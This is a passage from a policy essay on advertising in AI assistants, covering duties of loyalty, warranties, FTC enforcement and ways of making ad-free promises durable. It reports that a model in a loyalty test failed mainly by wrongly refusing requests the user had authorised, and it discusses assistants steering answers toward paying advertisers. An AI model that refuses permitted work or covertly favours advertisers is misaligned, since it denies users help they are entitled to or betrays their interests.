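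Both annuity studies suggest that a legal duty can improve advice without the commission bans described earlier. But a retiree who buys the wrong annuity can lose thousands of dollars and has a reason to sue, while someone who loses $10 after being steered to the wrong coffee grinder has little reason to.

### Proposals for AI

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, proposes that Congress impose a duty of loyalty on companies that build or run AI agents. The companies would have to disclose referral fees, affiliate deals and other commercial ties that could influence an agent. They could not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that "materially undermine" users' interests. They could use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use,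 such as advertising. The agent would also need the user's approval before taking certain high-stakes actions.

The limit on data would affect ChatGPT's current business most, because OpenAI uses the conversation to choose ads. Breaches of the ban on steering would be easier to dispute. A provider that raised an advertiser's share of answers from 40% to 45% could argue that the advertiser's product was nearly as good as the alternatives, so the change did not materially harm any user's interests.

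The proposal would also leave many answers uncovered. Like the pension law it follows, it applies only to the extent that a company performs a certain function, in this case acting on a user's behalf with authority the user has delegated. Someone who asks ChatGPT to recommend an espresso machine and then buys one in a shop may have delegated nothing, whereas letting ChatGPT buy the machine delegates the purchase. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe such duties.

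Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, would require providers of AI agents to register with the FTC and would prohibit agents from benefiting the provider "to the detriment of the user". It would also direct NIST, the government's standards institute, to develop ways of verifying an agent's identity and limiting its authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft would not require providers to adopt the resulting standard, and suggest making adoption a condition of registration. When they wrote in August, the bill was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects in the Senate.

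Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that courts can impose fiduciary duties on AI companies without waiting for Congress. An earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" never took hold in law. Marks thinks this was because people don't delegate decisions to a social network for a defined purpose or trust it as they trust an adviser. Companies do, however, market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions. Under Marks's approach, a court would examine how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself in conversation and how much people rely on it. The company could then owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role its system takes on, including a ban on kickbacks, and could not use boilerplate terms to escape them.

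Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts will impose a duty of loyalty on their own. They argue that agency law requires a person to control the agent's actions, and a ChatGPT user doesn't control OpenAI. Marks relies on a different tradition, in which courts can find a fiduciary relationship when one party has invited the other's trust. Both could be right about their own area of law, but relying on invited trust would leave a provider unsure of its duties until somebody sued. American officials have also taken a narrow view of trust. The assistant secretary of labor, Daniel Aronowitz, objected that the 2024 rule covered brokers and insurance agents who had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with their customers. A court that agreed might hesitate to find such a relationship between a user and a chatbot that warns people to check its answers.

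### Objections to a duty of loyalty

In a 2019 article on information fiduciaries, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, because directors already owe a duty to shareholders, who gain when the company exploits its users. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in healthcare and finance combine both duties, and that duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders. This resolves the legal problem, since directors may not break the law to raise profits, but it doesn't address Khan and Pozen's more practical concern that a company whose revenue depends on advertising will keep trying to evade the duty. A provider would still need payment terms that leave it little to gain from doing so.

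Critics can also object that "best interest" is too vague to apply to everyday questions. A user may care about price, noise or appearance, and a provider can't be sure which machine is best. But a fiduciary doesn't have to be right every time. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, compares an assistant to a child's guardian, who must act in good faith but may make honest mistakes. In cases of paid influence, a court could ask whether the answer would have been the same without the payment, which a ranking audit can test. It wouldn't need to decide which machine was best.

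The duty's vagueness is a more serious problem outside advertising. A loyal assistant might refuse to help someone choose a vape because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson would let it provide the information with a warning and refuse only in extreme cases, but concedes that it is hard to decide which cases are extreme enough. A provider could avoid much of this difficulty by accepting a duty limited to conflicts of interest.

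Compliance costs money whatever the duty covers. Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers and audits cost $10 million a year. A provider with a billion users would pay one cent per user, while a provider with a million would pay $10. A duty that applied equally to both could therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Erickson argues that law firms and medical offices cope with such duties and that the technology industry can afford them. OpenAI can, but it is less obvious that a start-up could. Legislators could exempt small providers, but their users would then lose protection.

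Finally, a provider can argue that seeing ads is a fair exchange for a free service, and Ji and colleagues' model supports the view that moderate advertising can leave people better off. A duty of loyalty need not prevent this exchange. Fiduciaries charge for their work, and a user who accepts a labelled ad below an answer can still receive an honest answer above it. If the provider also changed the answer, the user would be giving up something more without knowing it. The argument therefore supports letting users consent to ads, but it doesn't justify steering. A provider also can't rely on a vague notice to get that consent, given how little disclosure changed people's choices in the experiments on labels.

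### Terms that a provider could sign now

A provider can accept a limited duty of loyalty without waiting for Congress. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a survey of the consumer terms for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April 2026, which found that none accepted such a duty. The terms put most of the risk on users through accuracy warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability, and paying for a better plan generally didn't change this. Greenwood contrasts these providers with software companies that serve law firms, many of which agree to act as the firm's confidential agent because lawyers might otherwise lose the legal privilege that protects their clients' information. Other providers could accept a limited duty if customers demanded it.

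One option is a warranty, a contractual promise that a stated fact is true. OpenAI could warrant in its user terms that payment does not change which products ChatGPT recommends, how it orders them or how it describes them. A user who sued would have to prove that the statement was false, but not that OpenAI had meant to mislead anyone. The definitions and tolerance in the example policy would help both sides, because a court could otherwise take years to decide what "change" means.

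OpenAI could put a matching clause in its contracts with advertisers, stating that their payments do not influence answers. Under American law, outsiders can enforce a contract if the parties intended to give them that right, so the clause would need to name users as intended beneficiaries. The clause could also entitle advertisers to a refund if OpenAI favoured one of their rivals in its answers. A company that spends $1 million on a campaign has far more reason to investigate such favouritism than a user who may have lost $10.

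Ordinary damages would be too small to deter steering. In the coffee grinder example, steering costs each user $10 and earns the provider $11.20. Even if the provider got caught every time and fully compensated every user, it would still keep $1.20 a sale. The contract could instead fix the damages at, say, $50 for each affected user. The provider would then have a financial reason to keep its promise if the chance of detection exceeded 22.4% ($11.20 divided by $50).

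If that chance were only 5%, the sum would have to be at least $224. American courts refuse to enforce fixed damages that are out of proportion to the likely harm, so they might not enforce $224 for a $10 loss. They are more willing to accept a fixed sum when the harm is hard to prove, as it is here. Still, a provider would probably do better to raise the chance of detection through audits than to promise such large damages.

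The provider should also pay users automatically when an auditor confirms a breach. If only one user in ten claimed the $50, the expected cost would fall to $5 per affected user, and steering would be profitable even if detection were certain. The contract has to define who is affected. If steering raises a brand's share of answers from 40% to 45%, nobody can tell which five of every 45 users who were recommended the brand would otherwise have received a different recommendation. The simplest rule would be to pay everyone whose answer recommended the brand during the breach.

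### Testing whether a model keeps a loyalty contract

Greenwood also wrote a sample contract and a test of whether a model follows it. The approach, called Observable Contractual Loyalty, turns broad duties into behaviour that a tester can check. For example, a user asks an assistant to recommend a television under $800, and the assistant earns a 3% commission on certain Samsung sales. The assistant passes if it recommends the best option on its merits and discloses the commission, or if it excludes the products that earn it a commission and explains why.

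The test has 40 consumer scenarios and seven business ones. Greenwood put the duties into the system prompt of GPT-4o mini, an older and relatively small model, and used GPT-4o as the final judge. The model passed 33 of the consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. The failures clustered around requests that the user had authorised but the model wrongly refused, so an assistant can fail its user by being too cautious as well as by being disloyal.

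The model passed all three scenarios that involved a commission or kickback, but three are too few to support a general conclusion. The prompt also didn't include an instruction to favour anyone, unlike the prompts in the sponsored-flight experiments. A provider could use such a test to check for missing disclosures and unauthorised purchases, but would still need a ranking audit to detect paid influence.

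### Arbitration and changes to the terms

Other clauses in the user terms can make a warranty nearly worthless. Many American companies require customers to resolve disputes individually through private arbitration. The Supreme Court upheld this practice in AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), in which a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. Few people will arbitrate over $30. OpenAI's American terms of December 2024 required arbitration, ruled out class actions and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the past year. Users could opt out of arbitration, but only within 30 days.

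Arbitration doesn't always protect a company. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement in 2021 after customers' lawyers had filed about 75,000 separate claims over its Alexa devices, each with its own fees. But users can't count on lawyers to organise such a campaign over a purchase as small as a coffee grinder. A provider that wanted users to believe its warranty would exempt the warranty from its arbitration clause and limit on liability. The Labor Department's 2016 rule would similarly have preserved class actions.

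Companies also usually reserve the right to change their terms. In 2012 a federal court in Nevada refused to enforce the arbitration clause of Zappos, an online shoe shop, partly because Zappos could change its terms whenever it liked and so had not really committed to anything. A promise of loyalty could fail for the same reason. At a minimum, the provider should state that the old terms still govern every answer it gave before a change.

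### What the FTC can do about a broken promise

A provider can be liable for breaking a public promise even if the promise isn't in its contract. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and a false statement can count as deceptive if it would matter to a reasonable customer. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. OpenAI's promise that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers is specific enough to count as deceptive if it is false, and the FTC brought a case against LendEDU over a similar promise.

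The FTC has not required neutrality from companies that never promised it. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan notes that in 2013 the agency closed its investigation of bias in Google's search results without imposing a general duty of neutrality. Its AI cases have mostly concerned inflated claims about products, such as DoNotPay's "AI lawyer". On 30 September 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* that the agency had opened a wider investigation, but linked the investigation to harm from AI systems and escaped agents, not to advertising.

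Users can't sue under Section 5, and a first breach often costs a company little. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of recovering money for consumers directly through the federal courts, though slower routes remain. The agency usually settles cases through a consent order, in which the company agrees to change its conduct without admitting that it broke the law. Large penalties, now more than $50,000 per violation, apply if the company then breaks the order.

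Facebook's record shows how long this can take. The FTC accused the company of deceiving users about privacy, including by sharing personal information with advertisers after promising not to. The August 2012 order settling the case carried no fine but required Facebook to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, get clear consent before overriding users' settings and have an outside assessor check its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. In 2017 the assessor, PwC, reported that the programme was working effectively, though its review covered the period in which Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data.

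In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the order. Among other things, Facebook had collected phone numbers for account security and also used them for advertising. The fine was by far the agency's largest for a privacy violation, but only about 3% of the $167 billion in revenue Facebook earned from 2012 to 2018. Much of that revenue was unrelated to the breaches, so the comparison doesn't show whether breaking the order was profitable. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it would not deter the company. In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook's owner, Meta, of breaking the new order as well, which Meta disputed.

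Two other companies funded by advertising broke privacy orders. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, less than a year after its order became final. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for using phone numbers and email addresses in much the same way as Facebook. These cases show that even an order with outside assessments can fail to prevent the conduct it prohibits. They don't show how often companies comply, because the FTC publicises breaches more than compliance.

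The 2019 order against Facebook also required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the company was complying. A false certificate could bring personal civil or criminal penalties. OpenAI could ask its chief executive to sign a quarterly statement that payment had not affected ChatGPT's answers. Without an order, the chief executive would face much less personal risk, but a false statement would give the FTC another public claim to challenge.

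## Keeping the promise when the business changes

A chief executive who signs a statement about ChatGPT's answers this year can decline to sign another next year. Companies usually publish promises about advertising without an end date or a penalty for withdrawing them, so a promise made while ads are a small experiment may not last once the company depends on ad revenue.

### How long earlier promises lasted

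The table lists seven statements that technology companies or their founders made about advertising. Most are well known because the company later changed course, and promises that companies keep rarely make the news. The cases therefore can't show how often such promises fail.

| Statement | What backed it | How long it lasted | What changed | Were users told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's founders, 1998: ad-funded search engines will be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" | Nothing; it was a warning, not a promise | About two years | Google began selling ads in 2000 | Yes, the ads were visible |
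| Google, 2004: no payment for search results "or for inclusion or more frequent updating" | A statement to investors before a share sale | Eight years for product search; still Google's policy for ordinary web results | Google Shopping listed only merchants that paid | Yes, in a blog post and a notice on the page |
| Google, after buying DoubleClick: browsing records stay apart from names unless users opt in | A privacy policy, which the FTC could enforce | About nine years from the 2007 deal | Google rewrote the policy in June 2016 | Partly; Google asked existing users but switched the setting on for new accounts |
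| WhatsApp, 2012: a post titled "Why we don't sell ads" | A fee of about $1 a year, and later a clause in the founders' contracts | 13 years | Ads in the Updates tab from June 2025 | Yes, in an announcement |
| Perplexity: search should be "free from the influence of advertising-driven models" | Income from subscriptions | Until November 2024 | Perplexity tested ads, then withdrew them | Yes, in a blog post |
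| Sam Altman, May 2024: ads are a "last resort" | Nothing | 20 months | OpenAI announced ads in January 2026 | Yes, before the first ads |
| Jimmy Wales, 2002: no ads on Wikipedia | A licence that lets anyone copy the site | 24 years so far | Nothing yet | No change to report |

Google kept part of its 2004 promise and dropped the rest. Brin and Page compared Google to a well-run newspaper whose articles don't depend on advertisers' payments, and the company told investors that it didn't charge merchants to appear in Froogle, its product search. In May 2012 Google announced that its product search would become fully commercial. From that October, American merchants had to pay to appear, and their bids affected the order of the results. Google argued that merchants who paid would keep their prices and stock information up to date. But a shop that didn't pay disappeared from the results, even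 if it had the cheapest espresso machine. Google brought back free listings in April 2020.

DoubleClick placed ads on other companies' websites and recorded which sites people visited. For years Google kept those records separate from the names it held through Gmail and other accounts. In October 2016, the journalist Julia Angwin reported in ProPublica that Google had ended this separation. Google had deleted its commitment to keep the records separate from its privacy policy about four months earlier. It said it had updated its systems to match how people now used several devices.

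WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, had the most expensive safeguard. When Facebook bought the company in 2014, Koum told users they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". Acton told Forbes in 2018 that the founders' contracts let them collect all their remaining shares early if Facebook began "implementing monetization initiatives" without their consent. He tried to use the clause when he left in 2017, but Facebook replied that it was only exploring such initiatives. Acton didn't contest this and gave up about $850 million. The clause put a lot of money at stake, but the contract didn't settle what would count as a breach. The word "influence" in OpenAI's promise has the same weakness.

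The clause can't explain why WhatsApp had no ads for another eight years. Facebook had plenty of other income, and it shelved a plan for ads around 2020. The ads now appear in a separate tab, not in private chats, so Koum's 2014 statement is still true if "communication" means messages.

Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions in the United States in November 2024, saying that subscriptions alone wouldn't bring in enough money to share with publishers. It stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025, and in February 2026 its executives said they were phasing ads out because users might start to doubt every answer. The ads had also earned little, so giving them up cost Perplexity less than it would cost OpenAI, and nothing prevents Perplexity from bringing them back.

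Altman's remark was an opinion about business models, so calling the launch of ads a broken promise is a little harsh. Project Liberty's *Your chatbot is now sponsored* (2026) quotes a more relevant comment from 2024, when Altman said that people who paid for ChatGPT knew its answers were "not influenced by advertisers". OpenAI now gives the same assurance to people who pay nothing and see ads, although the payment was what made it believable. By June 2026 OpenAI's executives were courting advertisers at the industry's festival in Cannes, as AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes OpenAI says we are clearly in the advertising business now* describes.

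Some promises survive a change in the business because they cover very little. Project Liberty's newsletter contrasts Mark Zuckerberg's 2010 pledge that Facebook would never sell users' information with the advertising business the company built on that information. But a company can charge advertisers to reach certain users without handing over any data, so the business didn't in itself break the pledge. The newsletter also quotes Dan Taylor, a Google vice-president, saying there were "no current plans" for ads in the Gemini app, which Google could later introduce without contradicting him.

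### What has changed in ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI has expanded its advertising in almost every respect since February 2026 but has barely changed the wording of its promise about answers.

| | February 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans in the United States | Also people who aren't logged in; 89 countries |
| Format | A labelled listing below the answer | Also product carousels, ads with several images, and ads shown while ChatGPT makes an image |
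| Targeting | The current topic, past chats and past reactions to ads | Also location and custom audiences |
| Excluded topics | "Sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" | "Sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health, or politics" |
| Answers | "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" | "Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers" |
| Ways to avoid ads | More expensive plans, or a free option with tighter limits | The same |

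The first ChatGPT ads were simple and expensive. Advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand views, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. In May OpenAI opened a self-service system to American businesses of all sizes. These businesses could also reach people who weren't logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. Digiday's *Brands can now customize how their ads appear in ChatGPT* describes new formats OpenAI offered that month, with buttons such as "shop now".

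Until August, each ad in ChatGPT showed one product from one advertiser. Digiday reported that OpenAI then began building carousels from retailers' product lists, with its own system choosing which products to show side by side. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a test that put several companies in one placement. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* that by the end of October, all advertisers could run ads with several images, and the standard ad took up more of the screen on desktop computers.

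Ad targeting widened over the same months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) lists location targeting and custom audiences, which are groups an advertiser defines, typically from its own customer records. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes new connections that let advertisers send sales data to OpenAI.

None of this broke a promise. OpenAI said in February that it would add formats, objectives and ways of buying, and that it would expand as its safeguards matured. Its list of what "will always remain true" covered independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users, but not sensitive topics.

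The rules on topics are the part of the February announcement that is now inaccurate. OpenAI relaxed these rules in April. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) found the original sentence still in place in August, even though OpenAI had updated the announcement three times. A user who relied on that sentence would have expected no ads near questions about health, but in SE Ranking's July data, ads appeared with 28.69% of commercial prompts about healthcare. Search Engine Journal rightly cautions that this doesn't show a breach of the newer rules, because a question about buying health insurance is not a conversation about someone's illness.

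The list of permitted advertisers has changed quickly too. On 12 August, Search Engine Journal reported that law firms could not advertise their services. By the end of the month, OpenAI had allowed licensed lawyers in the United States to advertise.

Some rules have become stricter. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* compared OpenAI's ad policy with a copy saved on 29 April and found that the company had added "mental and personal health conversations" to the contexts where ads can't appear. OpenAI also kept its more expensive plans free of ads.

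The unchanged sentence about answers is only weak evidence that the answers themselves haven't changed. Anyone can see a carousel or count the countries, so OpenAI has to announce such changes or expect others to notice them, but it could weaken answer independence and leave the sentence as it is. The incentive to do so has grown with the programme's annualised revenue, which PPC Land gives as $100 million in late March and OpenAI put at $1 billion by the end of August. If tilting the answers added 2% to revenue, as in the earlier invented example, G would have risen from $2 million to $20 million a year in five months.

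### Making a change visible

A provider can promise to announce any change to its commerce policy before it takes effect. If Google had emailed every user 90 days before deleting the DoubleClick sentence, privacy groups could have complained to the FTC before Google combined any records. Two such groups did not complain until December 2016.

Advance notice alone doesn't stop a determined company. Merchants had more than four months' warning of the change to Google Shopping, and it still went ahead. Notice works better when users can leave. In January 2021, WhatsApp told users to accept new terms on sharing data with Facebook by 8 February. Many people installed rival apps, and WhatsApp postponed the deadline to 15 May but kept the terms.

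Archived versions let outsiders find changes that a company hasn't announced, but only if someone compares them. Marketing Brew did this with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A company can ask the archive to exclude its pages, so a provider that wanted to reassure users would publish every old version itself and deposit copies with someone else. Google keeps old versions of its privacy policy online, which made the DoubleClick change easy to confirm once somebody looked.

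A dated change log spares readers most of that work. OpenAI's log for its ad policies records seven revisions since the first version in March, including some that critics might dislike. But the entries for April and May don't mention the new protection for personal health conversations that Marketing Brew found. OpenAI gained nothing by leaving out a stricter rule, which suggests carelessness more than concealment, but the log could miss a weakened rule in the same way. OpenAI could avoid the problem by generating the log automatically from the old and new text and adding its reasons by hand.

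OpenAI's help page for users about ads has no change log, and the date at the top reads "Updated: yesterday". With a change log, users could see when "health" became "personal health" and what OpenAI meant by the added word.

### Making a change expensive

Some of these devices give other people a say. The WhatsApp founders' clause was a private version of trustee consent, and it would have been stronger if an arbitrator had decided whether Facebook was "implementing" anything. It also depended on two people who could leave. A provider could instead give the same right to an outside body that would remain after the provider's founders leave, with the safeguards against late notice discussed earlier.

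Facebook's experience with user votes was discouraging. From 2009 it let users vote on policy changes, and the result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. About 669,000 people voted in December and 88% opposed the plan, but with a billion users the threshold was roughly 300 million, so Facebook went ahead. The same rule would require 360 million votes at ChatGPT's present size.

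A provider could instead ask 1,000 randomly chosen users, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, and drop any change that most of them rejected. Nobody knows how such a sample would have voted in 2012, because the people who took part were probably those who objected most. The provider would also have to let someone else write the question, since the same proposal could be described as "Would you like more free messages?" or "May advertisers influence your answers?"

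Refunds work only for people who have paid. If WhatsApp had owed each of its roughly 450 million users $1 for introducing ads, the cost would have been $450 million, a little over 2% of the $19 billion Facebook agreed to pay for the company. A refund is more useful on ChatGPT's Go plan, whose subscribers pay $8 a month and still see ads. If OpenAI had 20 million of these subscribers and had agreed to refund six months' fees for weakening its promise about answers, the change would cost it $960 million. Free users would get nothing, and they have no other way to be compensated.

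A fixed sum also matters less as the business grows. The same $960 million would equal nearly a year of advertising revenue at the August rate but less than 1% of OpenAI's $100 billion goal for 2030. A provider could set the total as a share of the previous year's advertising revenue and divide it among all users, including those on the free plan.

If users can easily export their data, they can leave more easily when a company breaks its promise, which gives the company a reason to keep it. For example, when one of Wikipedia's organisers raised the possibility of advertising in early 2002, a group of Spanish-speaking volunteers copied the Spanish articles to a new site, as the licence allowed. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, then announced that it would carry no ads. The volunteers had other complaints, but their departure showed that the site could lose the people who wrote it.

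Data export would have done less for WhatsApp's users, because a saved chat history is of little use on an app that their friends don't use. An assistant is useful whether or not a user's friends have it, so someone who can transfer their conversations, saved preferences and custom instructions to a rival in a few minutes loses very little by switching. The provider would need to supply the data in a form that other assistants can read, and export would be most useful if at least one good rival had no ads.

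### Measures that trigger a pause

Most of these devices apply when the policy's wording changes. A provider can also commit to stop selling ads if a published measure shows that its answers or labels have worsened. OpenAI already cites measures when it expands. It cited its trust metrics in March and wrote in August that measures of trust, relevance and experience had "remained strong", but it gave no figures either time. If it had published a minimum beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether its measures met that minimum when it expanded in August.

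The measure has to detect breaches of the promise, and trust scores would miss influence that users don't notice. A better measure is the change in how often answers name a brand when its ads are running. OpenAI may soon have a convenient way to collect this data. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, it is exploring experiments with three measurement companies in which ads run in some regions but not others, to find out how many extra sales the ads cause. An auditor could compare ChatGPT's answers across the same regions. If a coffee brand's ads ran in a random half of American cities, answers should name the brand equally often in both halves.

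A 30-day pause in ads would be a real penalty, costing OpenAI about $82 million at ad revenue of $1 billion a year. The provider also needs protection against false alarms. If a monthly test had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a compliant provider, that provider would have a 46% chance of at least one pause in a year. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce that chance to below 3%, if the errors were independent, but would delay the pause by a month when the breach was real.

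The provider should decide in advance who can end the pause, because a company losing nearly $3 million a day will be tempted to declare the problem solved. An outside auditor could rerun the test and publish the result before the ads return.

### What to leave open

These devices can also lock a company into a bad decision. If OpenAI had bound itself in 2024 never to sell ads, it might have had to cut free users' limits or find the money elsewhere, and Ji and colleagues' model suggests some of those users would have been worse off. Perplexity was free to try ads and drop them when it decided they damaged trust too much.

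A provider can avoid this by using expensive commitment devices only for its promise about answers. It can treat changes to prices, countries and ad formats as ordinary business decisions and record them in a dated log. It can give longer notice of changes to targeting and excluded topics, because those affect privacy. It should also state that the promise binds any company that buys the assistant, since WhatsApp's founders could no longer guarantee their promise after they sold the company.

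A promise with a fixed term may be more believable than OpenAI's "always". For example, a company could promise independent answers until the end of 2031 and owe its users money if it withdraws sooner. Users would have time before the term ends to decide whether to stay under the next terms.
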